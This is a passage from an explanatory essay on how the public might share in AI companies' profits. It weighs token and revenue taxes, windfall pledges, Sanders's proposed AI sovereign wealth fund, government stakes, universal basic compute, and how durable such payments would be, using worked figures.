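The best-developed American tax bill doesn't appear to make that distinction. H.R. 10044, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, would tax large AI companies on either the value of the tokens they sell or their revenue from AI services, whichever brings in more. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the starting rates as 2% on tokens and 3% on revenue while unemployment is at or below 5%. The rates rise with unemployment. The money would go to a new agency that funds jobs in housing, infrastructure, child care and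 elder care. The House referred the bill to two committees, according to the official record of the U.S. Congress.

*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) quotes Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, pointing out that the tax will raise little if AI doesn't replace many jobs. That is an advantage over a fixed levy. But at current revenues the tax would be small even if unemployment rose soon. At a 3% rate, a company with $70 billion in revenue would pay $2.1 billion, enough for 42,000 jobs at $50,000 each. One percentage point of American unemployment is about 1.7 million people. Employing them all at that cost would take $85 billion, more than the company's whole revenue.

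Other American proposals would tax different things. Osmonbekov lists Senator Ron Wyden's plan to change how data centres are taxed and Senator Elizabeth Warren's call for a tax based partly on their energy use. Bill Gates wants taxes on tokens and robots because he thinks the present system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his firm would be willing to pay a 10% token tax. *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026) reports that Senator Brian Schatz was drafting a tax on AI companies' revenue and an automatic government response if unemployment stayed above 5.5% for two quarters.

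Each of these tax bases covers too much or too little. A tax on computing hardware also hits weather forecasting, while a token tax misses a company that runs a free model on its own machines. Casar's bill tries to close that gap by taxing a company that deploys such a model "to reduce workforce costs", but that purpose is hard to prove when the company also had other reasons. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) argues that governments should separate AI software from computers, robots and other capital, because taxes on them have different effects. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that critics found the older idea of a robot tax hard to define, administer and justify. Tokens are easier to count, and The American Prospect's *Tax AI Create Jobs* points out that AI companies already count them to bill their largest customers.

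Economists also disagree about whether governments should single out AI. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds in a theoretical model that taxing AI becomes worthwhile when people in cognitive jobs start to consider moving to manual ones. This is likely because the tax keeps pay for cognitive work higher, which gives them less reason to leave. Statisticians can track the wages and job moves that this condition depends on, so a government could wait until it is met before introducing the tax. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no evidence of widespread labour-market disruption from AI.

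The laboratories have shown openness to taxes in their policy papers but have been silent about particular bills. Anthropic's October 2025 policy paper listed taxes on computing or tokens among its options for moderate disruption. OpenAI's paper recommends higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on earnings from AI. Neither company answered Osmonbekov's questions about whether it supported the taxes and public stakes that Congress was considering.

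### Pledges to give away a windfall

A company can promise to share its profits before anyone knows whether they will be large. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a Windfall Clause, a binding commitment to give away part of any profits that are extremely large relative to the world economy. In one example, a company would owe 1% of its profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of its profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of its profits above 10%.

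World output is now about $120 trillion, so a company with $1.2 trillion in yearly profit would owe about $11 billion, or $1.30 for each person alive. At $6 trillion in profit, it would owe about $970 billion, or nearly $120 each. The main attraction of the commitment is that it costs almost nothing at the profit levels investors think likely. No frontier laboratory is known to have signed one.

OpenAI once made a similar promise. When it began taking outside investment in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in and promised anything above the cap to the nonprofit that controlled it. It removed the caps in 2025, before the nonprofit had received any money from them, and gave the nonprofit about 26% of the company in ordinary shares. That may be a good exchange for the nonprofit if OpenAI does moderately well, but the old promise would have been worth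 far more if OpenAI's profits become enormous.

### A fund that owns half of AI

Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* argues for public ownership on the grounds that, as machines generate more income and workers earn less, income will go to those who "own the robots". Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would make the American public one of those owners. Any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI would have to issue new shares until the government held half of it. This would double the number of shares, so an investor's 10% stake would shrink to 5%.

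The U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, covers AI services, data centres, chips and advanced robotics. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) notes that this would include Tesla, Nvidia and Dell. (The payment would be about $1,000 a year, not a month as in the headline.) TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* puts the fund at an estimated $7 trillion. Paying out 5% of that each year would give each of 340 million Americans about $1,030.

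It isn't clear where the cash would come from. The bill bars payments that would require the fund to sell shares, so the fund would presumably have to rely on dividends. Large American companies pay a little over 1% of their market value in dividends each year. At 1.2%, a $7 trillion fund would receive $84 billion, or about $250 per person, but OpenAI and Anthropic are still making losses. Reason adds that the tax would probably depress the valuations behind the $7 trillion.

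Sanders's bill cites Alaska's oil fund as a precedent, but the comparison is only partly encouraging. Alaska built its fund over 50 years from a share of its oil royalties and invested it in many industries. Sanders's fund would hold investments in one industry, all bought at once at prices that may not last. Such investments can change value quickly: the government's stake in the chip maker Intel cost $8.9 billion in 2025, rose to $61 billion, and fell to about $41 billion within weeks, according to Mint.

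The fund would also have power over the companies. Seven commissioners would cast its votes and place representatives on boards, with instructions to promote workers' welfare, public safety, competition, the environment and financial soundness, even at the expense of profit. This power may matter more than the money to people who worry about losing influence over AI. However, the bill forbids the commission to use its votes in ways that coordinate competing companies, which would seem to rule out voting for several laboratories to slow down together.

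Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, collected senators' objections to government stakes. Mike Rounds fears that the government would back one company and then find a better one. This is a good argument against a single stake but not against a fund that owns half of every large AI company. Angus King raised a harder question, whether a government would pass a regulation that hurt the profits of a company it partly owned. Under Sanders's plan, a safety rule that cut AI companies' value by 10% would also cut every American's payment by about $100 a year. Voters might then oppose the rule, even though the commissioners had instructions to put safety first.

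The bill has virtually no chance of passing, according to TAG24. If it did become law, the companies or their shareholders might challenge its constitutionality, the Congressional Research Service says. A small voluntary stake is more likely. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5%, according to Abdullahi (2026), *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. The shares could seed the "Public Wealth Fund" that OpenAI proposed in April, according to American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds*. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that President Trump told TIME "I might" when asked about stakes in the two companies. By its account, Anthropic had held no such talks.

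The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* suggests that OpenAI may also be offering shares to win government contracts or the president's goodwill. Salvaggio (2026) calls OpenAI's paper a "policymercial". But OpenAI has funded some outside scrutiny. Its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 independent projects to test and build on the company's ideas. None of this makes the fund a bad idea, but a company that chooses its own terms is unlikely to offer the public much control. The Intel deal, which Trump treats as the model, came without a board seat.

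### What small stakes and levies would pay

Two illustrations give a sense of scale. The first uses $1.4 trillion, the valuation that CoinGape reports OpenAI was seeking.

2% stake: 0.02 × $1.4 trillion × 4% a year = $1.12 billion, or about $3.30 for each US resident

10% levy: 0.10 × $70 billion of revenue = $7 billion, or about $5.80 for each of 1.2 billion users

Even these amounts are optimistic. To pay all its shareholders 4% of $1.4 trillion, the company would need $56 billion a year, or 80% of $70 billion in revenue. A levy on revenue would also probably raise prices, so users would pay part of their own $5.80.

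If AI profits grew a hundredfold, and the company's value and revenue grew with them, the stake would yield about $330 a year per resident and the levy about $580 per user. Neither would replace a wage, though both would help a poor household. But profits, value and revenue need not grow together. If a company with $70 billion in revenue and a 1% margin doubled its revenue and raised its margin to 50%, its profit would rise a hundredfold, from $0.7 billion to $70 billion, while the levy would only double to about $11.70 per user. A levy on revenue therefore does badly in the case that most worries people, where AI companies make large profits and employ almost nobody. The stake does better because it follows profits, but only if the company pays them out. Today's price of $1.4 trillion also includes growth that investors already expect, so the shares might not rise a hundredfold.

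A larger stake increases both the return and the drawbacks. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that even 2% of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, which gives the government a reason to help the company grow.

### Computing power as a basic income

In 2024, Sam Altman suggested a "universal basic compute", in which everyone might receive a share of an advanced model's computing power instead of cash. People could use their share, sell it or donate it to a cause such as cancer research. The idea assumes that computing power will be the economy's most valuable resource, so a fixed share of it would hold its value better than a fixed sum of money.

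Existing schemes for sharing AI's gains are for researchers. iXBT's *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and AMD are putting more than $1 billion into the Genesis Mission, a US science programme. An associated platform, National Compute, offers researchers $100 million in computing credits and aims to pool 2 gigawatts of capacity by 2030.

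If 2 gigawatts were shared equally among 340 million Americans, each person would get just under 6 watts. If a modern AI chip with its cooling uses 1.5 kilowatts, each person could use one chip for between five and six minutes a day. Most people would presumably sell their minutes to the companies that already run the data centres. A cash payment would be simpler, since someone who has lost a job needs money for rent more than chip time, unless those companies could refuse to sell computing power to people they disliked.

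### Moving out of reach, and countries left out

Companies can avoid some of these charges by moving. If one country taxes data centres, a developer can build its next one elsewhere, although power supplies and export controls limit its choices. A tax on sales to a country's residents is harder to avoid because the customers don't move. This is another reason to prefer Korinek and Lockwood's consumption taxes in the first stage.

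A one-time levy on shares can't drive away a company that has already paid it, but it can discourage new companies. Sanders's bill would also take half of all newly issued shares. Suppose a company worth $100 billion, half of it already owned by the fund, raises $10 billion from new investors. It must give the fund one new share for each share it sells, so the investors will pay less per share. The company is then worth $110 billion, and the fund's half has grown from $50 billion to $55 billion at the expense of the existing private owners, who lose $5 billion. AI companies raise money constantly, so founders would have a strong reason to start new laboratories in other countries.

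Most countries have no large AI company to tax or own. Sanders's bill describes AI as the product of "humanity's collective intelligence" but pays only people in the United States. A data worker in Nairobi would get nothing from it or from a stake that OpenAI gave to the US government. The Windfall Clause was meant to benefit everyone, but it pays out only if profits become extraordinary.

Countries without AI companies can tax foreign companies' local sales, as Kenya does with digital services, but they need enough bargaining power to keep the tax. Canada dropped a 3% tax on large digital companies in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, because President Trump had broken off trade talks over it. A country can also buy shares in AI companies on the open market. Norway's sovereign wealth fund holds large stakes in American technology companies, but Norway had decades of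 oil income to invest. Poorer countries would need outside funding, which no current bill would provide.

### Payments that can be taken back

All four kinds of proposal depend on somebody continuing to pay. A licence fee ends if courts decide that training needs no licence, and a royalty ends with the contract. Legislatures can repeal taxes or spend the proceeds on something else. It therefore matters how hard each arrangement would be to undo once its recipients could no longer strike or threaten to leave.

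Alaska's experience suggests that a popular payment is safer than most, but still not secure. In 2016, during a budget crisis, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the yearly dividend, and residents got $1,022 instead of about $2,050. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the legislature had to approve the dividend each year. Alaska's constitution protects the money in the fund, but not the payment. Sanders's bill cites dividends that fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025, yet its own payments would depend on Congress in the same way. Alaskans' dividend was cut even though they could still vote and work.

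Shares given directly to individuals would be harder to take back, because the government would have to seize private property instead of dropping a payment from its budget. The United States has already enacted a small version of this in the "Trump accounts", which put $1,000 into stock-market funds for each child born between 2025 and 2028. According to the Congressional Research Service, a few large technology companies with significant AI activities make up more than 40% of the S&P 500's value, so a $1,000 account that tracks this index already holds over $400 of their stock. TAG24 reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would like to use equity in AI companies to seed these accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick prefers a national fund.

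If individuals own shares in AI companies, those who need money will sell them. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs cheaply, and a small group of buyers ended up with much of the country's industry. A government could forbid people to sell their AI shares, so that they could only collect dividends. That would stop them from selling too early, but households would then depend on the companies to pay dividends and on the government to keep the rule.
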